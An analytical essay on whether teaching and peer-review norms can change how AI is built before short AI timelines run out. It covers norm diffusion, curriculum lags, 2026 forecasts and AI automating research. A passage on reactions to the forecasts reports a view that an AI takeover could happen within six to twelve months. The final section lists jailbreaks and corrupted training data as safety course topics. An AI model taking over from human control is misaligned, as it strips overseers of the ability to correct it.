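# Whether changing AI research norms through education can work within short AI timelines

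## What is the argument about, and what has to happen in time?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Much of the work is technical, such as testing systems for dangerous behaviour and looking for ways to prevent it. Some people in the field also want to change what AI researchers and engineers regard as good practice. They want universities and training programmes to teach more careful ways of working, and reviewers for journals and conferences to insist on them. They expect that if enough of the field adopts these standards, it will build its systems differently.

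The problem with this plan is that it works slowly. A student who takes a new course this autumn will not be deciding how a company trains its largest model a year later. Forecasts of when AI will transform the world range from about a year to several decades. If the shorter forecasts are right, today's students may still be junior staff when it happens.

### What a norm is

A norm is a shared expectation in a professional group about what its members should do. Members maintain it by approving of people who follow it and disapproving of people who don't, and they often back it with formal rules. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, study how norms spread among states and treat disapproval as the sign that a norm exists. People who break a norm also tend to explain themselves. The United States kept justifying its land mines in South Korea,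 which would have been pointless if it had not recognised an emerging norm against them.

One example from AI research is the reporting of a model's known failures. Suppose a team finds that its new model answers medical questions well on average but occasionally invents a dose. If there is a norm of reporting failures, the team reports the invented doses alongside the average, because colleagues would think badly of a paper that left them out. Without that norm, the team could omit them and its reputation wouldn't suffer. AI safety research seems to be in between. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend) and found a real discussion of limitations in nine, but complete reporting in only one. This is a hint at most, because the sample was tiny and only one person coded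 the papers. But it illustrates how a field can firmly hold one norm while barely holding a closely related one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes norms as hard to change on purpose because, unlike laws, they can't be amended by a vote. A group can also obey official rules without keeping its norms. Navaie points out that an organisation could comply fully with the American and international standards for managing AI risk, and with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and still publish research that falls well short of good reporting.

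A skill is also different from a norm. An engineer may know how to look for a model's failures but never do it, or do it and not share the results. A course can therefore teach the technique well without changing the norm.

For education, the most important distinction is between norms and private beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates what a person thinks people ought to do from what that person believes *others* think people ought to do, and reports that often only the second affects behaviour. In one study it cites, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. A course could likewise produce thirty graduates who each privately favour publishing failures but keep quiet at work because they assume their colleagues don't care.

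Norm diffusion is the spread of a norm from the people who first hold it to the rest of a field. In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, a few committed people start by persuading others. Once a critical mass has adopted the norm, many others follow through imitation and a wish to conform, and eventually people take it for granted. Women's suffrage spread this way, taking from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty countries and then reaching some forty-eight more in twenty years. Many norms never reach critical mass, and Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has a theory of when a norm will, so their model can't predict dates. In the model, it also matters who adopts a norm. A ban on land mines, for example, needs the support of the countries that make them. The obvious counterparts in AI are the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models.

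### The hope and the objection

The case for teaching often begins with a comparison to medicine. Doctors have common aims, professional norms and ways of holding each other to account. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) argues that AI practice lacks these, so written ethical principles achieve little. It proposes teaching ethics within technical courses. Students would learn to check for bias as they learn machine learning. They would also attack AI systems to find unsafe behaviour, then discuss the experience to develop a sense of professional obligation, since the exercise alone would teach only a skill.

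The case for using peer review rests on reviewers' power as gatekeepers. A review norm is a requirement or expectation that reviewers apply to submitted papers, such as reporting limitations or releasing code. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021, first circulated in 2018) proposed that reviewers across computing make authors "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Hecht and colleagues expected this to change the technology as well as the papers. For instance, a researcher designing a system for online piecework would have to acknowledge that such systems encourage very low pay, and would ideally redesign it to prevent that. Any reviewer could start with the next paper they review. But Hecht and colleagues expected norms to take a good while to develop and some authors to submit boilerplate, which they still thought better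 than saying nothing about impacts.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, make a similar case with catastrophic risks in mind. They argue that good research sets precedents, safety concerns come to seem normal, and the precedents eventually become standards. They strongly emphasize safety culture, meaning the attitudes and beliefs about safety of the people who create a system. They also argue for starting early, because the designers of many early Internet protocols left security for later and the Internet is still less secure as a result.

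*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating safety culture as a part that an organisation can install. Culture affects which actions people regard as legitimate, but people still have to take those actions. That seems right, and it means that even with unlimited time, a new syllabus or reviewer form would be only a beginning.

The timing objection applies even if the teaching works perfectly. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, a guide for student organisers from early 2025, says bluntly that "fieldbuilding is on a deadline", where fieldbuilding means recruiting and training people for a field. It argues that once AI can do nearly all the work that people now do remotely, it will do the safety research too, and newly trained humans will have little to add. The guide therefore favours graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a difference within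 two or three years.

The same dispute appears in the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at the funder Coefficient Giving. One commenter expects many newcomers never to catch up with AI systems in research ability. Another replies that people often start doing useful work soon after they get involved. That may well be true, but changing norms through education requires senior practitioners, and gaining their authority is much harder than starting to do useful work. Senior practitioners here are people who decide how to design, train, test or release AI systems, whatever their age or title. This includes a 26-year-old with the final say over a safety test, but not a celebrated professor whom no developer consults.

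### The chain from a course to a system

For a new course or review rule to change how companies build AI, roughly this has to happen:

1. A university changes a course, or a conference changes its review rules.
2. Students take the course, or authors submit papers under the rules.
3. They take up the norm, and expect it of their colleagues too.
4. They join the organisations that matter, above all the frontier AI companies.
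5. They gain enough authority there to become senior practitioners.
6. They use that authority, and their organisations build systems differently.

Each link takes time. The lag is the sum of these delays:

L = t(rule change) + t(teaching or review) + t(uptake) + t(entry) + t(authority) + t(building)

The relevant period runs from when somebody sets out to change the course or the rule to when senior practitioners build systems differently. Several modest delays can add up to a long one. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that this process takes about five years for a book. The author has to plan it, win a contract, write it, wait for the publisher, and then wait another year or more for it to have much effect.

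The formula is a simplification. It overestimates the lag when stages overlap, as when a student picks up the norm during an internship at an AI company. It also doesn't specify whether the lag ends when the first graduate reaches a senior post or when enough graduates have done so to change what a company does. The second date comes much later and is usually the one that matters for norm diffusion.

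People also drop out along the way. Some students forget the norm or never accept it, many take jobs elsewhere, and most are never in charge of anything. These losses multiply from one link to the next, whereas delays only add. If four in five people got through each of the last five links (an invented and probably generous figure), only about a third would get through all five.

A channel is faster if it skips links. When a conference changes its rules, some of the authors affected already work at AI companies, so the change doesn't have to wait for them to join or, if they are senior, to be promoted. A norm that starts among a company's own senior staff skips the classroom as well, leaving only uptake and building. Review rules and company norms may therefore act faster than courses. However, review rules cover only work that goes through review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's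 insularity* reports that even the old guard of machine learning has largely given up on journals in favour of preprint servers, where authors post papers without waiting for reviewers.

### New people or changed minds

A group can come to hold a norm in two ways. In cohort replacement, new members join and old ones leave, and no individual changes. In conversion, existing members change their views or habits. In *Where does social change come from?*, Firebaugh set out to correct people's tendency to assume conversion when they hear that opinion has shifted. He writes that sometimes "public opinion changes because publics change". Sociologists usually apply the idea of cohort replacement to generations, but the encyclopedia entry *Cohort Change* notes that a cohort can also be a year's intake of graduate students or employees.

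The two are easy to separate on paper. Take a group of constant size and let r be the fraction of its posts that change hands in a year. Let n be the share of newcomers who hold the norm, d the share of leavers who held it, and c the change in the share among those who stay. Then:

yearly change in the share holding the norm = r × (n − d) + (1 − r) × c

The first term is replacement and the second is conversion. Suppose ten of 100 senior posts change hands in a year. If eight of the ten newcomers hold the norm and two of the ten leavers did, replacement raises the share of senior people who hold it by six percentage points. Doubling the number of excellent courses would barely speed this up, because r depends on how often senior jobs fall vacant. Conversion doesn't depend on vacancies, so six people out of 100 could change their minds in a week.

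Researchers have long argued over whether culture changes more because individuals change their minds or because new cohorts replace old ones. Vaisey (2023), in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, contrasts a model of "active updating", in which individuals respond to the mood of the times, with one of "settled dispositions", in which culture changes mainly as the population does. The bleakest version of the second model is the saying that science advances one funeral at a time, which is attributed, not quite accurately, to the physicist Max Planck. The balance between the two may also change over time. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes*, estimated each one's contribution to changes in American attitudes to same-sex relationships for three separate periods between 1973 and 2018.

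Courses for students change research norms mainly as those students replace the people now in senior posts. Review rules and company norms can lead the people already in those posts to adopt new norms, provided such people do change.

### In time for what?

The deadline in this argument is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of a civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. The term refers to AI's effects, whereas "artificial general intelligence" refers to what a system can do. A common yardstick, quoted in Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI*, is a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy, the funder now known as Coefficient Giving, used that yardstick but asked when such an impact might be more or less locked in, which could come before the impact itself. This is a problem for slow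 plans, because the chance to influence the people building AI could pass before the economy changes dramatically.

Definitions of transformative AI vary a good deal. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), looked at four and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Ord's rough threshold is AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chooses it because many plans need to produce results before that point, and those that mature later will probably suffer serious disruption. Other forecasters have other milestones in mind, so a forecast means little without its definition.

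An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated milestone. People usually give a single year, but a probability distribution over many years is better. Ord's main argument is that well-informed people disagree widely, and nobody can be sure the others are wrong. Many of those people are also very unsure of their own forecasts. The milestones are vague too. Ord compares forecasters to hikers climbing towards a cloud that has a clear edge when seen from the valley, but thickens so gradually on the way up that nobody can say at which step they entered it.

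Naming a single year can also mislead people about what the forecaster believes. These distributions tend to have an early peak and a long tail of later dates, so the forecaster may think the milestone will probably not have arrived by the most likely single year. Ord remarks in the Forethought essay that listeners take a named year as the time when they may start complaining that the milestone hasn't arrived.

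Because AI timelines are uncertain, a course that takes L years to have an effect has some probability of being in time. Each step it can skip between teaching and that effect raises the probability.

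## How many years do current forecasts leave?

Forecasts made in 2026 for the arrival of extremely capable AI range from 2027 to the second half of the century. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. On 10 November, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Toby Ord's forecast in the Forethought essay covers a much wider span. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events).

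| Source and date | Milestone | Method | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Trend extrapolations, a simulation model and judgement | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | As above | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Ord in Forethought, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Personal judgement | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
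| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Survey | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, median 2050, 75% by 2065 |

SAR is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without its AI researchers. The AI Futures Project bases its dates on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

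The survey defined AGI strictly, as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Most of the panel must also agree that such a system exists. The forecast dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. The superforecasters' median was slightly earlier, at 2047.

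### The estimate behind the November forecast

As late as August, the AI Futures Project expected a longer wait. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason the group has since shortened its forecasts is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises an eleven-week study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, staffing and computing power. Their main measure was an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October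 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) isn't the cause.

These numbers are uncertain. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR estimated AI's contribution.

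Lifland and colleagues take METR's figures to mean that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, starting from a simple product:

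effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If training compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve more than twice as fast to double the combined growth rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Improving efficiency takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up roughly four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

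The dates come from extending trends like these. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a simple example from August for an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which is AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Kokotajlo assumed that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need a speed-up of twenty. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028. But Anthropic's staff had reported a speed-up of four in an April survey. Starting from four instead of two moves the date to about September 2027, so the forecast depends heavily on an input that nobody has measured well.

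In November the group tried several extrapolations for SAR:

- Extending the recent trend in research taste, meaning skill at choosing what to try, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI handles gives late 2027.
- Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
- Running the group's full model, and keeping only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up today, gives a median of February 2027.

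The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on one company's data, and some rely on its employees' impressions. People seem to be poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median speed-up of three times, but an increase of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR had tentative reasons to doubt even those figures.

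### Why the dates are decades apart

Part of the gap comes from definitions. A company could have an SAR while lawyers and accountants still outperformed AI at their own jobs, which would mean AI had not yet met the survey's definition of AGI. Experts in the survey also forecast how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, they gave a 35% chance to levels 9 and 10 combined, but their answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. They therefore expect AI as transformative as the agricultural revolution much sooner than their AGI dates suggest.

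They also answered before the latest evidence came out. The Forecasting Research Institute finished its survey on 11 May, almost six months before METR's report. One of its questions was already going out of date by then. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Ord's forecast is also older than METR's report. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises an interview recorded on 2 July in which he repeated his median of 2038.

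Ord's reasons don't depend much on the latest benchmark, though. AI has gone from poor to near-perfect scores on test after test, but nobody knows how many more tests lie between today's systems and AGI. Recent leaps have come mostly in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer and the model can try again. Ord says an AI learning to run a café at a profit would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. He also expects growth in computing power to slow. Even so, he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

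Forecasts also depend on who makes them. The survey panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, while the AI Futures Project is a handful of people who have spent years studying fast scenarios. Its members also disagree with each other. In August, Kokotajlo was 90% confident of an Automated Coder by April 2030. Eli Lifland, using the same model with different inputs and judgements, was 90% confident of one only by October 2070.

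### Who has been right so far

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

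Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In December 2024, a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most. It scored 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, which many people had dismissed as hype, was more accurate, with events moving at 70–90% of its predicted pace.

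This is a good reason to think the survey's dates are too late, but not a reason to accept the earliest dates. Eighteen months is a short test, and many of the misses happened for the same reason: forecasters weren't sure the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. They underestimated what AI could do, but most of them correctly expected it to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, so the record doesn't show that they underestimated how quickly AI would change the world.

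### The case against 2027

The best reply to the November forecasts is *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), published on 22 November. Tadepalli had at first endorsed METR's findings, and gives several reasons for the change of mind.

One is the computing power that researchers use for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive would want to give them more of it. Tadepalli calculates that if experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

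Tadepalli also finds the claimed gains in labour implausible. The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls in which Anthropic's staff clicked emoji on Slack. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing power, to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a labour speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 10–12% faster. That probably understates AI's contribution, since GPT-5.2 was already helping, and OpenAI's experience may differ from Anthropic's. Still, the gap between 1.3 and 12 is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the higher figure.

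Google DeepMind's public models have caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, which is also some evidence against the November forecasts. If better internal models were the key to faster research, Google DeepMind should have fallen further behind.

Another objection, from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), is that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. Naam compared task lengths implied by benchmark trends with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and the gap was growing. Anthropic hasn't released comparable data, so the comparison may miss the company that is furthest ahead.

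Other reactions vary widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, and reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover could happen within six to twelve months. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but is less sure that this will lead to a runaway acceleration, because a shortage of computing power could still slow progress.

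Davidson seems right to separate the question of whether AI research will be automated from whether automated research would soon produce AI that beats experts at everything. Tadepalli makes the same point about the METR report, which is evidence only about the first question. The sceptics have seriously weakened the case that automated research would soon produce such AI. They have done less to weaken the case that AI research will be automated, though they give good reasons to allow more time for it than the AI Futures Project does. The automation of AI research may be what matters for human research norms.

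### Which milestone is the deadline?

Mowshowitz lists several events that people confuse when they talk about timelines, including when AI gains some ability, when it changes the physical world, when human decisions can no longer affect the outcome, and when AI has taken over AI research and people are effectively no longer involved.

A human norm affects research through the choices of the people who hold it. A graduate who has learned to investigate odd results before scaling up a model will have few chances to apply that lesson if AI systems choose the experiments, read the results and decide what to try next. The deadline for such a norm is therefore when AI starts making most research choices, even if the rest of society still looks much as it does today.

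That moment could come well before transformative AI in Ord's sense. In Wiblin's interview, Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who has never had a job. He thinks it might need six months to twenty years to become competent at senior work, depending on the job. Even someone who accepts all of Ord's caution about the wider economy may therefore have to expect an early deadline for norms about AI research.

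AI already does a large share of that research, though it does some tasks better than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's agents now do three days of work for each day its human researchers do, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. More detailed figures from November, reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, show that without human help the agents finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

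METR's assessments of Anthropic's models changed quickly in 2026. In May, METR (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. However, METR had found in October that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers told METR they saw "signs of life".

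People still make the decisions that matter most to senior practitioners. At OpenAI they set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Todd extends Anthropic's own figures and calculates that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might be close to doing all of it by the end of that year.

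Some research norms would stop mattering sooner than others. Norms about how to design an experiment or report its failures matter less as AI takes over that work, unless developers build them into the models. A norm against releasing an untested system can matter for as long as a person has to approve the release. That could be years longer if companies keep people in charge of such decisions and those people still understand enough of the research to refuse.

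## How long does it take to change what students are taught?

An American university can take anywhere from a few weeks to about a decade to start teaching new material, depending mostly on how many people have to agree to it.

### How often courses change

The best evidence on how well university teaching keeps up with research comes from two researchers at Yale. Biasi and Ma (2022), in *The Education-Innovation Gap*, collected 1.7 million syllabi from nearly 800 American institutions, dating from 1998 to 2018. They compared these with 20 million articles from leading academic journals, in five steps:

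1. They turn each syllabus and article into a list of academic terms, and record how often each term appears.
2. They give less weight to terms that were already common when the document came out. "Programming" appears in most computer science syllabi, so it doesn't help to tell them apart, whereas "natural language processing" does.
3. They calculate how similar each syllabus is to each article, on a scale from 0 (no terms in common) to 1 (the same terms in the same proportions).
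4. They average each syllabus's similarity to a batch of older articles, and then to a batch of recent ones. The ages depend on how quickly research in the field dates, but are typically about 16 years and 2 years.
5. They divide the first average by the second:

gap = 100 × (average similarity to older research) / (average similarity to recent research)

A syllabus with an average similarity of 0.18 to the older articles and 0.20 to the recent ones would have a gap of 90. A course with more dated content would have a higher gap. A long or wordy syllabus gets no advantage, because the gap is a ratio and the extra words affect both averages.

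The average gap is 93.9. To lower the gap from the 75th percentile (97.7) to the 25th (89.8), an instructor would have to replace about 70% of the academic content of a typical syllabus.

Biasi and Ma then looked at what happens when a course changes instructors. The gap is flat in the years before the change, then falls by about 0.2 as soon as the new instructor arrives, equivalent to updating roughly 10% of a typical syllabus. The fall is largest in science and technology courses and in graduate courses. In basic undergraduate courses, it's too small to distinguish from zero. Biasi and Ma conclude that people who teach the same course for many years tend not to update it.

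If that's right, courses, like professions, change partly when new people replace old ones, and a university that wants new content may have to wait for a new teacher. Even then, most of the old syllabus stays the same.

A flat gap fits either neglect of the syllabus or small, regular updates that keep pace with the field. The comparison articles get newer every year, so a course that never changes should slowly fall behind. But Biasi and Ma also adjust for trends that all courses share, which would hide that drift if most courses never changed.

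Applying this result to AI norms raises two bigger problems. The data end in 2018, before the boom in generative AI, and AI teachers may now have less choice about updating their courses. "I teach AI... and I have to update the course every year," one instructor said at the roundtables described in *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025).

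The gap also measures knowledge, not norms. An instructor could add the latest training methods, drop the only class on reporting failures, and still narrow the gap. Another could start taking marks off students who hide failed experiments, which might do a lot to strengthen the norm of reporting failures without changing the list of topics.

Instructors who publish more tend to teach newer material, especially in graduate courses. New safety material will therefore probably appear first in graduate courses taught by safety researchers.

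### The official timetable

Anyone who wants every computer science student to learn something might start with the curriculum guidelines that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, now writes with two partner organisations. ACM/IEEE-CS/AAAI's *Introduction to CS2023* (2024) lists editions from 1968, 1978, 1991, 2001, 2013 and 2023, with an interim revision in 2008. The latest edition, ACM/IEEE-CS/AAAI's *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (2024), took about three years, from early 2021 to January 2024. At the usual pace, the next one would arrive in about 2033, years after the AI Futures Project expects AI to match the best human AI researchers.

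The guidelines set out core topics that every graduate must know, and estimate the teaching hours they need. AI gets 12 of the 270 core hours in the 2023 edition and got none in 2013, according to Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*. The 2013 figure probably describes only the first of that edition's two tiers, which makes the comparison a little unfair. Every degree had to cover all 165 hours of the first tier and at least 80% of the 143 hours in the second, according to ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* (2024). Still, 12 hours is less than a third of one ordinary course, and the core has shrunk from 308 hours to 270, so a new compulsory topic would have to compete with existing topics for fewer hours.

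Research norms would be easier to add through ethics teaching. The task force tried to include a unit on society, ethics and the profession in every other subject area, so an instructor could discuss failure reporting while teaching machine learning. *Do I Have to Take This Class?* (2025) also notes that ABET, which accredits computer science degrees, already requires universities to prepare students to take ethical principles into account in their work. A department could teach a research norm under that requirement without waiting for the criteria to change.

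It's unclear how much the guidelines change what universities do. *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum* reports that universities and colleges worldwide use them, but Muzny and colleagues couldn't find documentation of any university applying them to its whole curriculum.

Universities can act without new guidelines, but their own procedures take time too. Muzny and colleagues put the approval of a new AI degree at one to two years, and the universities' published timetables agree:

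- The University of Kansas' *Getting Started* guide gives an average of 18 months from idea to implementation.
- Arizona State University's *Curriculum Planning Timeline* (2023) allows 13 to 15 months for approval after a department submits its initial plan.
- The University of Hartford plans for 24 months from idea to enrolled students.
- Sonoma State University's *New Degree Programs* page warns of up to two years.

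Changing an existing degree isn't necessarily quicker. At the University of Alabama, changes to a degree take effect only in the autumn and need final approval before admissions open for that term, generally 15 to 18 months earlier. Missing that deadline, even by a week, delays the change by a year.

Students may then have to wait until later in their degree to take an AI course. *CRA Summit Report on AI Undergraduate and Graduate Education and Research* (Tadimalla, Jones et al., 2025) describes an analysis of 113 universities at which students needed an average of 4.4 semesters before they could take one, and seven at the slowest, which is almost the whole degree. The main cause is the mathematics and programming that students have to take first. Some departments are trying to shorten the wait by replacing several mathematics courses with a single "Math for AI" course.

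### Why AI degrees are multiplying anyway

Despite this slow process, universities have created many AI degrees. Muzny and colleagues searched the websites of 569 universities, which produce 86% of American computer science graduates. They found 62 AI majors at the end of January 2026 and 73 in April, an increase of 18% in about three months. They cite an earlier count of only 19 universities with AI bachelor's degrees in 2023.

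Some of the latest increase may come from better searching, because the researchers also accept corrections from users, but most of it is probably real. Dozens of universities went through the same slow process at roughly the same time, so the increase doesn't mean that universities now decide quickly. If approval takes one to two years, a major that appeared in spring 2026 probably began as a proposal in 2024 or early 2025.

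They also had a strong reason to start. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that enrolment in computer science majors at American four-year universities fell by 11% between 2024 and 2025. One dean said at Cowit and colleagues' roundtables that the university had resisted AI programmes until it noticed it had a hundred fewer first-year computer science students. The University of Idaho's Faculty Senate approved an AI degree in February 2026, to start that autumn. The Argonaut's *Bachelor of Science in artificial intelligence at UI approved by Faculty Senate* (2026) reports that competition was one of the reasons, since Boise State University had launched its own degree the year before.

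Research norms don't have that kind of commercial pressure behind them. Few applicants are likely to choose a university because it's strict about reporting failed experiments.

Some of the new degrees include ethics. Of the 66 majors whose requirements Muzny and colleagues could analyse, 37.9% require a course on AI ethics, as do 24.1% of 87 minors. These figures leave out ethics taught within technical courses, an approach many educators now recommend. But an ethics course may cover bias and privacy at length without teaching students how to run or report risky research.

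AI majors also reach few people so far. Only 104 students graduated with AI bachelor's degrees in 2023, according to the earlier count. Many future AI researchers will take ordinary computing degrees, which often don't require any AI. Cowit and colleagues describe a survey of large American computing departments in which 60% of the 56 that replied did not require an AI course for their general degree in 2023–24.

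### Who would teach it?

After a university approves a course, it still needs somebody to teach it. In the same survey, 95% of departments named a lack of faculty as the top obstacle to offering more AI teaching. Students already struggle to get places in AI courses, and one roundtable participant came from a department with three faculty members.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found little evidence for the usual explanation, that technology companies hire the professors. It reported that many new PhDs still wanted academic careers, but universities hadn't created enough posts for them. Participants in Cowit and colleagues' roundtables, however, described AI staff leaving their own departments for better-paid jobs. Both could be true, since a small department can lose its only AI specialist to a company even if the country has plenty of willing candidates.

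The shortage may be easing. Stanford HAI reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% from 2022 to 2024, with all of the growth going to academia. It also cites projections that faculty in the two countries will grow by 12%, from 6,683 in 2024–25 to 7,501 in 2026–27, though these figures cover all of computing. If Biasi and Ma are right about new instructors, this hiring should update some courses as well as add places.

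Existing staff often don't have time to redesign what they teach. Roundtable participants complained that they had to do this work unpaid at weekends and over the summer, while promotion depended on grants and publications. Some also said they and their colleagues had no training in teaching ethics, which is a serious obstacle to spreading norms through technical courses.

Poorer institutions are in a worse position. The Computing Research Association's *Lowering Barriers to AI Education at Institutions with Limited Resources* (2026) reports that AI teaching there tends to stall without outside incentives such as grants or pressure from accreditors. It found no consensus on what AI education means or where it belongs in a degree, and teachers were each working out their own approach. These findings come from a workshop of ten people, but they fit those of the much larger roundtables.

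### What AI safety courses contain

Some leading universities already teach AI safety. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) reviewed a selection of courses and found a common pattern in which students learn how AI systems work, then study how those systems can fail, then practise looking for failures or proposing remedies.

Stanford's CS120 is an introductory undergraduate course that focuses on interpretability (working out what is happening inside a model) and robustness to attack. In Princeton's COS597Q seminar, students replicate or extend technical safety papers. Carnegie Mellon's 15-783 covers problems such as corrupted training data, leaks of private information and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Berkeley students run their own introductory course, with readings and a few small coding projects.

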